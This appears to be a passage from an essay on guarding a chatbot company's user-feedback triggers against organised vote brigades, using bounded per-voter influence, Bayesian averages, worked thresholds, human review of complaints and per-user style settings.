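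A company can also limit how much any one voter affects the result, without judging the voters. The standard in *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah et al., 2022) is that removing one voter's ratings never changes any score by more than a fixed amount, L. Removing k voters therefore changes a score by at most k × L. This guarantee is useful when votes are sparse, because dishonest voters may outnumber honest ones on a particular item and can then set even the median to whatever they want.

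The Bayesian average described earlier has this property, provided that each person gets one vote per topic. With C imaginary votes, one real vote can't move the score by more than 1/(C + 1). Suppose a chatbot company expects 10% of votes on a topic to be negative, adds 99 imaginary votes to match, and triggers a correction when the score goes above 20%. No single person can then move the score by more than one percentage point. If 12 trolls vote thumbs-down on a topic that has no other votes, the score is

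(12 + 9.9) / (12 + 99) = 19.7%

The trigger stays off, as the company intended. But it would also stay off if the 12 people were blind and all voted thumbs-down because an update had made the chatbot's tables unreadable by their screen readers. Their votes would be justified, but the score would again be 19.7%.

Changing the limit changes how many people it takes to get a correction, whoever they are:

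| Most that one vote can move the score | Imaginary votes | Thumbs-down needed to trigger a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 9 | 2 |
| 1 point | 99 | 13 |
| 0.1 points | 999 | 125 |

The 300 organised voters from the start of this section would get past all three limits. To stop them, the company would need at least 2,400 imaginary votes, and then 300 people with a real problem couldn't trigger a correction either. Random sampling can also miss people with a real problem. If the company questioned 1,000 of its million users, it would have about a 1% chance of reaching any of the 12 blind users.

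A rule based only on the number of votes cannot accept complaints from 12 honest people and reject those from 300 dishonest ones. The company needs other information, which in this case a staff member can get in a few minutes by opening a table with a screen reader. As with the thresholds described earlier, the limit can be strict for automatic corrections and much looser for human review. A brigade could try to flood the staff with false reports, but staff have to check a complaint only once, even if 300 people make it.

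Checking complaints doesn't help when they are about taste, because nobody can test whether GPT-4o's warmth was a good thing. But the company can still limit the effect of a campaign by changing the product only for the people who ask. When OpenAI let users choose a friendlier style, those who missed GPT-4o could have something closer to it without changing anyone else's answers. An organised group that demanded the same setting would change only the answers its own members get.
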